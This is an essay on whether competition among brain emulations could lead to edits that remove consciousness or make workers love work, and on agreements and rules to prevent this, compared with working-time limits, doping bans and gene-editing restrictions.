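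If experience uses no resources and contributes nothing, competition gives nobody a reason to remove it or to keep it. A lineage of emulated workers could then lose consciousness as a side effect of edits made for other purposes, just as it could lose its sense of humour. Consciousness could therefore disappear even if the second condition is not met, although competition would not have pushed it out.

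The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares the process to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In 1967 he put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had lost everything they did not need for copying and shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The essay suggests that people could cut away their minds in the same way, one unneeded part at a time, until no experience was left.

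Spiegelman's experiment shows that selection can quickly strip down something complicated through small steps. But his RNA strands only had to be copied, and he supplied everything else they needed. Emulations would have to keep finding customers whose needs change, so many more of their parts would stay useful.

### Hanson and Bostrom on efficient minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson avoids the question of whether emulations are conscious. Caplan quotes him explaining that a book would be unreadable if it kept reminding people "I'm not making any philosophical claims here". Caplan thinks Hanson's lack of interest in the lives of biological humans makes sense only if emulations are conscious.

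Hanson comes closer to taking a position in his replies to readers. Under one of Caplan's posts on Econlib, a reader named Tom West argued that anyone able to emulate a brain would know how to keep the intellect and suppress self-awareness. Hanson answered that we know of no "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while leaving the rest working. West replied that researchers would have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on. Both were discussing self-awareness, which may not be the same as experience, since a mouse can presumably feel pain without thinking about itself.

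Hanson's fuller answer is to Scott Alexander, who worries in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) about two edits. One would work like a permanent dose of a stimulant and keep a worker's mind from drifting. The other would give employers control of the worker's reward centres. Alexander is not sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, since they would be "not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". But he has described a dull or narrow inner life rather than the absence of one. A surgeon absorbed in an operation is fully conscious, and a worker who could think only about the task might be too.

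Hanson replies that the parts of a human mind exist because they once helped our ancestors compete. He expects that repairing and repurposing these parts will make more sense than throwing them out. For example, letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. He cannot see "thoughtless workers being the most productive" in the early period his book covers, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

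In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that repeated modification could eventually leave the whole workforce unconscious. He is mostly concerned with the long term and Hanson with an "early" period, so both could be right. But that early period may be long enough for a great deal of modification. At a thousand times human speed, the researchers doing the editing would experience its year or two of clock time as one or two thousand years. Hanson's better defence is that minds are hard to understand. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor agrees that emulations are too opaque for anyone to redesign dramatically for quite a while.

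Bostrom thinks the danger is clearest with artificial intelligence not copied from a brain. Its engineers need not start from a human mind, so the third condition no longer matters. If the machines had no experiences and did the work for less than an emulation's hardware costs, consciousness would disappear from the workforce without anyone editing a mind. Nobody has established whether the AI systems that already do paid work feel anything. If they feel nothing, much skilled work does not require consciousness.

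### What a world without experience would lack

If only experience has value, an economy of unconscious workers would be worth nothing in itself, however much it produced. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) says it is nonsense to talk about the "welfare" of machines that simulate feelings without having any. He thinks that preferring a world with trillions of such machines and no humans to the present world could be the worst mistake about values anyone has ever made.

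The same views imply that losing consciousness would sometimes be an improvement. If competition selected anxious workers who wished they had never existed, someone who counts only pleasure and pain should be glad for those workers to stop feeling anything. The loss would be greatest in Hanson's version of the future, where the workers are mostly content.

Under other theories of well-being, an unconscious life might still go well in some respects. If satisfying a desire is good for someone even when she feels nothing, an unconscious engineer might benefit from building a pump she wants to build. Under an objective list theory that includes achievement, building it could also be good for her, though it is hard to see how she could have a friendship without feeling anything for her friends. Many people would deny that she can want or achieve anything. If they are right, her life is empty under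 these theories too.

Some philosophers have thought that a world could be valuable without being good for anyone. G. E. Moore (1903) imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better for the beautiful one to exist. Someone who agrees with him could find some value in the cities and theorems of an unconscious civilisation. But Moore thought the greatest goods were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, both of which require experience.

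Preserving consciousness might also not be enough. A guest interviewed by Qureshi and Wiblin considers a being whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It feels no pleasure or pain and wants nothing, and the guest is inclined to think it has no moral claim on anyone. If that is right, a long series of edits could destroy almost everything that matters about a worker's experience and still leave her conscious. A rule that required only that emulations stay conscious would permit those edits.

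## What a collective agreement against the edits would have to do

A clan that dislikes editing its members to love work may still do it, because it cannot rely on its rivals to refuse. Suppose two clans of accountants, the Adlers and the Brandts, compete for the same clients. These invented scores show how each clan rates each outcome before anyone edits a mind.

| | Brandts refuse | Brandts edit |
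|---|---|---|
| Adlers refuse | 3 each | Adlers 1, Brandts 4 |
| Adlers edit | Adlers 4, Brandts 1 | 2 each |

If the Brandts refuse to edit themselves, the Adlers can take most of the Brandts' clients by editing, and get 4 instead of 3. If the Brandts edit, the Adlers will lose their own clients unless they edit too, so editing gets them 2 instead of 1. The Adlers therefore do better by editing, whatever the Brandts do. The Brandts are in the same position, so both clans edit and get 2, although both could have had 3 if both had refused.

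Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refuse would not solve it, because each clan would gain by breaking the promise while the other kept it. A fine of 2 points for editing would solve it if someone could enforce it. A clan that edited alone would then get 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both refused.

### Hockey players who wanted a rule

The economist Thomas Schelling described people in a similar position in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a hockey stick. Other players told *Newsweek* why they still didn't wear helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do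 it. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarks that people who watched the games on Boston television knew he didn't.

Players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better than his opponents, but once they take off their helmets too, everyone runs a greater risk and nobody has an advantage. The column applies the same argument to overtime laws, since staying late improves a worker's chance of promotion only until her colleagues stay late as well. It concludes that the rules people support may reveal more about their values than their individual choices do. Likewise, an accountant who edits herself to keep her clients has not shown that she wants a profession in which everyone does so.

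Schelling also considers how many people must join an agreement before it benefits its members. Suppose there are eleven clans. As the number of other clans that refuse the edit rises from none to ten, a clan's score for refusing rises steadily from 1 to 3, and its score for editing from 2 to 4. If seven clans agree to refuse and the other four edit, the seven get 2.2 each and the four get 3.4 each. The seven might resent the difference, but they are still better off than if everyone edited, when each would get 2.

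This result holds only if the four outsiders stay the same size. Schelling points out that drivers who stay at home cannot relieve congestion if an unlimited supply of other cars can take their place. Edited copies could fill a labour market in the same way. An agreement that left even one clan free to edit and copy itself without limit might therefore not help the clans that joined it.

### Why the rule has to come before the edits

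A hockey league can introduce a helmet rule at any time, because playing without one does not make players stop caring about head injuries. About 30% of National Hockey League players still wore no helmet in the 1978–79 season, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*. Soon afterwards, the league required new players to wear them.

An edit to what people want can remove the support for a rule against it. Before the edit, the Adlers rated the outcome in which both clans refuse at 3 and the one in which both edit at 2. Afterwards they might rate them at 1 and 5. They would then have no reason to vote to reverse the edit, and they would probably vote against any limit on their hours. An edit that only removed the need for sleep would be different, because the Adlers would still want to see their friends. If they found that everyone had spent the extra hours working, they could vote for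 a limit, as the hockey players did. A rule about desires, unlike one about sleep, would therefore have to be agreed before people had seen the results.

Unedited workers might have little time to pass an agreement. Suppose there are 90 unedited accountants and 10 edited ones, each copy has a vote, and only the edited accountants copy themselves, doubling in number every month. The unedited accountants would win a vote 90 to 80 after three months, but lose it 160 to 90 after four.

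The league also exempted players who had signed their first professional contract before 1 June 1979, provided they signed a waiver. According to the NHL, Craig MacTavish was the last to play without a helmet. That exemption ended as the players retired, but one for emulations who already had the edit might never end, since their owners could keep copying them. The rule would have to forbid new copies of edited minds as well as new edits.

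In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling says that many people seem to have two selves, such as one that desperately wants to drink and another that wants just as much to stay sober. He says a former heroin user can take a different route to work to avoid the place where he used to take the drug. A clan that signs an agreement while it still values its evenings is taking a similar precaution. But the former user may have felt both desires many times and know which life he prefers, while the clan has not yet lived with the edit.

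Whether the outcome is good depends on whose values are used to judge it. By the edited minds' values, any sufficiently thorough edit is a success. A government could even edit everyone to hate work and love leisure, and its citizens would endorse that too. Using the unedited minds' values instead would let those who happened to come first rule over everyone who comes later. Foragers might have banned farming if they could, and few of their descendants would have been grateful for the ban.

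A hedonist would judge the outcomes by happiness, not by either set of values. If edited minds are happier, she would say that the table's scores are wrong and that competition leads both clans to the best outcome. The case for an agreement therefore requires believing that a life can be worse for lacking friendship or play even if it is just as happy, or that what people want before the edit matters.

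The unedited clans have a good claim to decide whether the edits should go ahead now, because they would lose something they want. It is less clear that they should decide for all time. But refusing now leaves the choice more open than editing does, because a clan that edits away its interest in friends is unlikely to ask for it back.

### Bostrom's case against leaving it to the market

Bostrom suggests that playful minds may need special protection, even though they could spend their own money on play and governments do not usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves. His reasons are that more productive rivals might take their property, that their tastes might drift, and that their survival may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they helped to pay.

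Suppose a million people would each pay 10 units to ensure that playful minds exist in the distant future, which would cost a million units in total. Together they value it at ten times its cost. But each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the playful minds disappear. This could happen even if property were secure and nobody's tastes changed.

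One response would be to prevent minds without a love of play from arising. Software can check that a copy is identical to its original before anyone runs it, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the effects of learning, growth and new combinations of abilities. Preventing every surprise might require a ban on experiment and social change, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. Some people today would also happily give up leisure to get ahead, so the trait already exists.

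He therefore proposes to change which traits are profitable. A complete ban on handing one's faculties over to rented modules would make many tasks less efficient. He prefers to tax the practice, subsidise minds that keep play and consciousness, and ban the most dangerous types outright.

The same policy could apply to work-loving edits. An unedited accountant who works 12 hours a day breaks even at 2 units an hour, and an edited one who works 16 hours breaks even at 1.5. If the government wanted unedited accountants to do a tenth of the work, it could tax each edited hour 0.05 units and use the revenue to subsidize each unedited hour by 0.45. Both kinds of accountant could then charge 1.55. Edited workers would still win the contracts in a job where the edit saved 0.8 units an hour instead of 0.5, so the edits would go where they were most useful.

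Clients in this example pay about 3% more than in a country without the tax. Bostrom argues that a country with such a tax would eventually lose to rivals that cared only about output, because selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. The penalty could take a while to matter. If both economies doubled about once a month and the tax slowed growth by 3%, the untaxed economy would be about 29% larger after one year and three and a half times as large after five. A country that wanted unedited accountants to do half the work would have to accept a price of 1.75, which is 17% more than its rival's, and would fall behind much sooner.

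Bostrom thinks only a singleton could escape this competition, because it would have no rivals. He allows that it might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement, and that it could leave most of life alone. But he concedes that creating one might increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. The same lack of rivals that would let a singleton protect leisure would leave the victims of a bad one with nowhere to go. He leaves open whether anyone should promote one now.

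### The Hanson–Hughes debate

Hanson and Hughes (2006) argued by email about more specific rules. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He wanted redistribution from rich to poor, a basic income, and government action to slow the transition, because he thought an economy that doubled every couple of weeks would be dangerous and undemocratic. He said the law should cap work at 50 hours a week, even if everyone could take drugs to stay awake. He also wanted it to ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and to require every emulation to spend at least 30% of its computing on itself.

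Hanson replied that he had analysed a world with little regulation because economists usually start there, not because he recommended it. He also asked who the poor would be. A copy living at subsistence is poor, but a clan with a million such copies may be rich. A biological human may own more than any of the copies and still be poorer relative to the cost of staying alive. In his 1994 paper, Hanson had said politicians who felt forced to act should tax emulations and copies instead of banning them, and compensate those who lost out. But he added in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Hughes said he could support a roughly equal society without first settling such questions. That is reasonable when stating an aim, but a tax office would have to settle them.

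Hanson mainly objected that raising emulations' pay far above the cost of running them requires preventing the vast majority of them from existing. He thinks it is good to create lives worth living, so he considers this a serious drawback, though not a decisive one. Hughes answered that only existing people have rights. He compared limits on copying to laws that sent children to school instead of factories, which also gave people less economic reason to have children.

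Hanson's objection applies to rules that raise wages for everyone, but much less to rules that only protect rest. Suppose clients spend 24,000 units a day on accounting, whatever the fee. At 1.5 units an hour they buy 16,000 hours, enough to support 1,000 edited accountants who work 16 hours each. If a rule kept the fee at 2, they would buy 12,000 hours, enough for 1,000 unedited accountants who work 12 hours each. The clients would get a quarter less work, but the number of accountants would be the same. If the rule raised the fee to 20, there would be work for only 100 accountants, and the other 900 would not exist.

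The temptation to cheat also grows with the gap between the legal wage and the cost of running an emulation. Hanson and Hughes discussed a hypothetical businessman who needs 10,000 workers. If an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100 a year, hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not complain. Hanson concluded that inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many people it takes to make each product. He found it hard to imagine a government raising pay to more than ten times the unregulated level.

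Hughes thought that technology would make enforcement cheaper. He said he broke the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because nobody could afford enough police. A tracker in every car would make it possible to fine every speeding driver, and voters could then decide which limit they wanted. The two men agreed that the rules would need global governance to stop employers from moving to "free wage zones". Even a modest rule would need it, since a saving of 25% is a good reason to send the accounts abroad.

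### Five rules and the ways round them

| Rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on hours | To work longer than one's rivals | To get more done in each hour | Replace each copy when it reaches the limit |
| Minimum pay per copy | To undercut rivals on price | To be the most productive applicant for fewer jobs | Employ copies of oneself, or charge workers inflated rent for hardware |
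| Limit on copying | To accept subsistence pay | To earn more than others | Make pirate copies, or run the legal ones faster |
| Licence for edits | To edit oneself to keep a job | To be the kind of person employers copy | Edit abroad, or select the keenest people and moments |
| Guaranteed income | To edit oneself to survive | To edit oneself to get richer | Make more copies to claim more income |

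An employer could easily evade a weekly cap on hours by running a copy for 50 hours, deleting it and starting another from the same saved state. Hughes's rule that emulations must keep 30% of their computing for themselves is harder to evade, because a copy that worked for 50 hours would have to run for at least another 21 for its own purposes.

But his rule would also increase the reward for editing away sleep. If hardware costs 1 unit an hour, an emulation that sleeps for 8 hours a day and takes 7.2 hours of leisure has 8.8 hours left for work, so it must earn 2.73 units per hour of work to break even. One that needs no sleep can work for 16.8 hours and needs only 1.43 units, which is 48% less. Without the rule, if neither took any leisure, they would need 1.5 and 1 units, a difference of 33%.

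Minimum pay does little for workers who can't find jobs. If every accountant must receive 4 units an hour, a firm gains nothing by hiring one who would accept less, so it will choose whoever gets the most done. An unedited accountant could live comfortably on that pay, but she might need the edit to get hired.

Limits on copying could keep pay well above subsistence, which would make the edits optional for everyone who had work. Regulators would have to limit total subjective running time, not just the number of copies, because ten copies running at a thousand times human speed do as much work as 10,000 at ordinary speed. They would also have to stop clans from selling their allowances, because edited clans could earn more from each hour and would buy up everyone else's.

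To enforce a licence for edits, an office could keep each person's original scan and compare new copies with it before anyone ran them. This would work for copies of the original scan, but employers would usually want to copy a worker who had already learned the job. Her saved state would differ from the scan because of what she had learned since, and an inspector would have to distinguish the effects of training from those of an edit. Licensing edits also wouldn't stop firms from copying people who loved work without being edited.

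A guaranteed income would remove the threat of eviction but, given Bostrom's warning about free copying, governments could not offer one to every new copy. They could instead require a copy's maker to provide for it. If capital earns about 2.3% a day during a boom, an endowment of about 1,040 units, the price of 43 days of hardware, would cover the 24-unit daily hardware bill of a copy running at ordinary human speed. A prosperous clan could afford that. The copy could then refuse any later edit, but its maker could still edit it before it first ran, so the rules would also have to require a licence for edits. Together, the endowment and the licence would deal with both eviction and lenders who fund only edited copies.

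The agreement would also have to say whose consent counts. In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022), Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, because someone may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. A licensing office that accepted a signature as proof of a free choice would therefore miss the most important cases.

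Elections pose a similar problem. If each copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough copies could outvote everybody else. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. If the first gave each clan the same number of votes, copying would not increase a clan's power there. Unedited clans could then block a repeal as long as they held a majority of that chamber, even if edited copies vastly outnumbered unedited ones.

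### Police who never change their minds

Shulman suggests how rival powers could enforce an agreement without trusting one another. Suppose the Adlers and the Brandts each govern a country and sign a treaty against the edits. They would form inspection teams of copies from both clans and run them inside a program that anyone could examine and that protected the inspectors from tampering. The inspectors on a team would watch the same sensory feeds, and any of them could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. Operators would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry military secrets home.

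A single jurisdiction could in principle have one such inspector for every resident. If each ran at the same speed as the person it watched, this would double the hardware needed and raise an unedited accountant's break-even wage from 2 units an hour to 4. One inspector for every hundred residents would add only 1% to the hardware, though a clan might then risk hiding a few edited copies among the rest. The inspectors would also have to be minds that accept having their memories erased repeatedly. Shulman expects superorganisms to supply them, so the agreement might need help from some of the groups it was meant to restrain.

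Edits to desire are especially difficult to police because they can make citizens stop caring about the rule against them. Inspectors restored from files that a clan saved before the edits began would help, because they would still value leisure and enforce the rule even if most citizens no longer cared about it. They would enforce a bad rule just as steadfastly. Shulman says the same methods could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human regimes sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A police force restored every morning from the same file would have no time to develop doubts, so the clans would need to agree in advance on who could order the operators to stop restoring it.

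## How well limits on working hours, doping and human gene editing have held

Governments and sports bodies have tried to limit some ways of getting ahead by stopping workers from staying later than their colleagues, athletes from taking drugs, and doctors from altering children's genes. Nobody has asked an emulated clan to give up a profitable edit, but how well these limits have held is some guide to whether the Adlers and the Brandts could keep their promise.

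### Associates and partners

Associates, the new lawyers at large American firms, work for years in the hope of becoming partners, who own the firm and share its income. If fifty partners split the profits equally and one slackens, bringing in $100,000 less, he loses only $2,000 and the others lose the rest. The partners therefore want to admit people who will work hard even when they earn little extra for it.

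Law firms can't directly observe which associates are willing to work long hours, so they look at how many hours each has billed to clients. Associates who would rather go home know this and stay late too, which raises the hours a keen associate must bill to stand out. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, call this a rat race, in which associates work inefficiently long hours, and they found support for it in data they collected from two large firms.

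Their survey asked associates whether they would rather take a raise as more money for the same hours, the same money for fewer hours, or a bigger increase in pay for longer hours. Most chose fewer hours. In an ordinary market, a firm could profit by offering shorter days for less pay. But the first firm to do so would attract the associates who most wanted to work shorter hours, and its partners would not want to share their income with them. So each firm keeps its long hours, even if all the firms would do better with shorter ones.

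Two firms are a small sample, and long hours may have another purpose. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* explains long hours as a quick way to find talent. A firm that gives associates heavy workloads, and dismisses those it doesn't promote, learns sooner who would make a good partner. If that is right, the long hours have some value, and a cap would slow the search for partners.

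On either account, the hours are long because the partners lack information about their associates. This weakens the comparison with emulations, whose owner could get that information by testing copies. An emulated associate would not need to stay late to prove her devotion if she could show the partners a technician's record of an edit that made her love the law. But she would then be competing through the edit, and an associate without it would look like a bad risk. If pay were close to subsistence, she would also need to work long hours to support herself, whereas associates at large firms earn many times what they need to live.

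### A 48-hour limit that workers can sign away

The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours. Britain put it into law in 1998 but let individual workers opt out by signing an agreement with their employer. Many employers used this opt-out as the easiest way round the limit.

Eurofound's *Research highlights limited impact of working time regulations* describes British research from April 2001, which found that the law limiting the working week to 48 hours had made little or no difference to most organisations. Some employers ignored it and took advantage of workers who did not know their rights. According to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, only one worker in three knew about the limit. Four million people were working more than 48 hours a week, 700,000 more than in 1992, when there was no limit.

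A TUC analysis reported by Personnel Today found that the number of employees working more than 48 hours a week had dropped by 17.5% from its 1998 peak of four million, to about 3.3 million. The political blog Left Foot Forward estimated that by 2015 about a million fewer people worked such hours because of the European rules. It applied the 1998 share of employees working long hours to the larger workforce of 2015, which gave 4.5 million, and subtracted the actual number. The blog attributed the whole difference to the law, including the effect of other causes such as changes in the kinds of jobs people did, so its estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

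How freely workers signed the opt-out is also disputed. In a 2003 TUC poll, one in three of those who had signed said they had no choice. Personnel Today reported that a survey of more than 750 people working long hours, by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, which represents personnel managers, found that around three-quarters had signed by choice. The two organisations' conclusions differed more than their results, since both surveys found that most workers had signed willingly but a large minority had not.

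Neither result shows how many people worked long hours because their colleagues did. An associate who signs the opt-out because her colleagues have signed can truthfully say that no employer pressed her. Britain's business department (BIS) argued in *The impact of the working time regulations on the UK labour market* that ending the opt-out would hurt workers, citing survey evidence that most of those working more than 48 hours a week would not want to cut their hours if it meant less money. But a worker who cuts her hours alone gives up pay and perhaps a promotion. If everyone's hours fell together, she would lose the pay but would not fall behind her colleagues for promotion. A survey about cutting one's own hours is therefore weak evidence of whether workers would want a limit that applied to everyone, as the hockey players' secret ballots on helmets suggest.

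The same review found that annual leave had increased since the directive. Workers can waive the 48-hour limit but not their minimum paid leave. Other things may have contributed to the increase, but it fits the idea that limits hold better when individuals cannot waive them. Britain's record is poor evidence about a firm cap on hours because workers could opt out of the limit. It is more relevant to a law that allowed work-loving edits only with the worker's signed consent. Under such a law, rivals' edits would put pressure on workers to sign.

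### What athletes admit and what tests find

Doping in sport is the closest human parallel to editing oneself to keep up with a rival. A runner who takes a banned drug changes her own body, gains an advantage only if her rivals don't do the same, and may do it mainly because she thinks they have.

In 2011, researchers surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete used a rule based on private information, such as a friend's birthday, to decide whether to answer a question about doping or a harmless one. The researchers never learned which question any athlete answered, so athletes could admit to doping without exposing themselves.

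Suppose the rule assigns two-thirds of the athletes the doping question and a third a harmless one to which half will truthfully answer yes. About 17% of all athletes will then say yes to the harmless question. If 40% of all athletes say yes, the other 23% must be answering the doping question. Dividing 23% by two-thirds gives about 35%, the share of athletes asked about doping who doped.

The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* cites results published in 2018 by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, who estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Biological tests at the same events caught 0.5% and 3.6%.

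These estimates may be too high, because some people ignore the instructions. In the invented example, if nobody had doped but a fifth of the athletes ticked an answer at random, the formula would report that 10% of them had. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) estimated about 21% for the World Championships and 11% for the Pan-Arab Games, using a different kind of anonymous question that athletes had answered at the same two events. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods and defended the original one, arguing that the newer one underestimates doping.

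The choice of method matters a great deal for Doha, where the survey estimate is 16 times the share of failed tests on one method and only 3 times on the other. It matters less for the World Championships, where even the lower estimate is about 40 times the share who failed a test.

Later surveys of other groups have produced lower figures. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, between 6.5% and 9.2% of American athletes reported using a banned substance or method in the previous year. Athletes may have under-reported because their careers were at stake. Doping was no more common in the sports that the American anti-doping agency considers most at risk, possibly because the agency tests those athletes most, and they must name an hour of every day when a tester could find them. An earlier survey of about 3,000 triathletes, mentioned in *A Comparison of the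 Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*, estimated that 13% had used drugs to improve their physical performance in the past year, and 15% to improve attention, memory or concentration.

Testing can be useful even when many more athletes admit to doping than fail tests. A survey covers a whole year, while a test at a championship can detect only what is still in the body that week, so an athlete who stopped in time would truthfully admit to doping and also pass. Repeated tests can also catch more dopers over time. If each test had a 1% chance of catching a doper, twenty tests over a career would catch about 18% of them. Testing may also deter some athletes, but nobody knows how many would dope if it were legal. Still, the gap between admissions and failed tests shows that a sport can have a popular rule, a worldwide testing programme and career-ending penalties, and still have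 many people who break the rule and are never caught. A clan that used published test results to judge whether its rivals were keeping a treaty would badly underestimate the cheating.

### One known breach in gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that a couple had had babies from embryos he had edited. He said he wanted to protect the children from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China later amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited embryos, as reported in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

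*Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, he was still the only researcher known to have done this. The rule therefore appears to have held far better over eight years than the ban on doping, even without a global law. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no country has a law that explicitly permits the practice, but the restrictions vary. In the United States, Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups raised concerns. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's cloning ban covers heritable editing.

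Breaking the limits on editing embryos has so far offered little benefit, however. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disorder can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease. Intelligence and personality depend on many genes as well as on upbringing, and nobody knows which combination to change. Doctors also cannot be sure that an edit has reached every cell of an embryo, because examining all the cells would destroy it. A parent who wanted a child to outperform all others would also have to wait two decades for the result.

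No one can be sure that He Jiankui was the only person to produce gene-edited babies. His work became known largely because he announced it. McCarthy describes a girl's death in a Chinese trial of a non-heritable gene-editing treatment for which her parents say they paid $860,000. The hospital's ethics board decided that the treatment was "definitely related" to her death, but the doctors did not make the death public, and *Nature* published results from related research. Outsiders learned of the death when *Science* and Retraction Watch investigated. It had stayed hidden for months even though it involved a leading hospital, so the birth of a healthy gene-edited baby at a private clinic could stay hidden for much longer.

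Companies have begun preparing for when embryo editing works. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that reporters linked in 2025 to plans for editing embryos. Preventive has raised $30 million, and according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* it has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder says it has no plans to implant embryos now and will publish its safety results before considering a trial. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. The new company describes itself as "solely focused on research" and says it will work only in the United States.

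Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), she introduces a couple who have donated embryos to the company and invested in it. The wife had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition that often leads to cancer, and she doesn't want to pass it on. Few people would be comfortable telling her not to hope for a cure. But Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, believes such companies are really interested in improving babies, which Tie denies.

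A ban on work-loving edits would face a similar challenge. The first emulation to ask for an exception might have severe insomnia, or depression that makes every task miserable. The edit that helped her would be hard to distinguish from one that let a healthy accountant work until midnight, so a licensing office that approved the treatment would also be helping to develop the enhancement.

Some governments are tightening their rules before the technology arrives. Japanese guidelines already forbade implanting an edited embryo, but doing so carried no penalty (JST 2025). On 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law with prison sentences of up to ten years, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory but must send the government a plan and wait 60 days. The penalties take effect on 24 July 2027,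 according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*, more than eight and a half years after He Jiankui's announcement.

A national ban can still push patients abroad. Bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR she fears that "genome-editing tourism" will come next. No standards with credible international oversight exist yet, though Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for them in the medical journal *JAMA*, as described in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

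### What would be different for emulations

The table sets the human cases beside a ban on work-loving edits. The last row assumes an economy like the one Hanson describes.

| Rule | Reward for breaking it | Ease of detection | Jurisdictions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour week in Britain | Pay and promotion | Easy where employers keep records, but the opt-out makes long hours legal | One country, under a European directive | A career takes decades |
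| Ban on doping | Medals and income | Hard, because traces fade | Most countries, under a shared code | A drug can work within weeks |
| Limits on heritable editing | Small so far | Hard unless somebody talks | Each country has its own rules | A child takes about 20 years to grow up |
| Ban on work-loving edits | Customers, and perhaps survival | Depends on access to files and hardware | Every place that can run an emulation | The economy might double within weeks |

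Emulations would have more to gain from breaking a ban on self-editing than people do in any of the human cases. An associate who misses a partnership can find another job, and a runner who refuses drugs may only miss a medal. An emulated accountant who obeyed the ban while her rivals secretly broke it might lose the hardware she runs on.

Sports bodies also have a power over cheats that a regulator of emulations would lack. They can take back a medal, which is worth something only because they recognise it. They keep old samples, retest them when methods improve, and have stripped athletes of medals years after a race. But a set of accounts is just as useful to a client even if the emulated accountant who prepared it was illegally edited. The regulator would have to persuade clients to refuse such work, as race organisers refuse banned runners, and clients would save money by not asking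 about edits.

Edits to an emulated worker could be much easier to detect than doping, because an archive can keep every version of a mind, while traces of a drug leave the body. An inspector with the original scan, the training records and the running copy could in principle trace each change. But this works only if the clan hands over all its files. It could keep one edited copy on a private computer, much as an athlete keeps drugs at home, and the inspector would find nothing wrong with the others.

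An undetected edited worker would matter far more than an undetected doped athlete, because she could be copied. A doped runner can enter only one race at a time, and her rivals lose only the places she takes. Suppose accounting pays 2 units an hour. An edited accountant who works 16 hours a day on hardware that costs 24 units a day makes a daily surplus of 8 units. A million copies of her would make 8 million a day, until the extra work lowered the fee. If one copy doubled every week, there would be about a thousand after ten weeks and a million after twenty. An inspectorate that took twenty weeks to find a breach instead of ten would therefore have about a thousand times as many illegal minds to deal with. It would also have to decide what to do with them, since they may have done nothing wrong and deleting them might be killing.

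A clan of a million emulated minds would be hard to hide because it would need a lot of hardware and electricity, but inspectors who found the computers would still have to recognise the edit. If testers examine a hundred athletes who all dope in different ways, and each test has a 5% chance of working, they can expect to catch about five. But a test that cannot recognise the edit in one of a hundred identical copies will fail on the other ninety-nine too. Extra copies of an illegal mind therefore give inspectors more chances to detect it only if they vary the tests.

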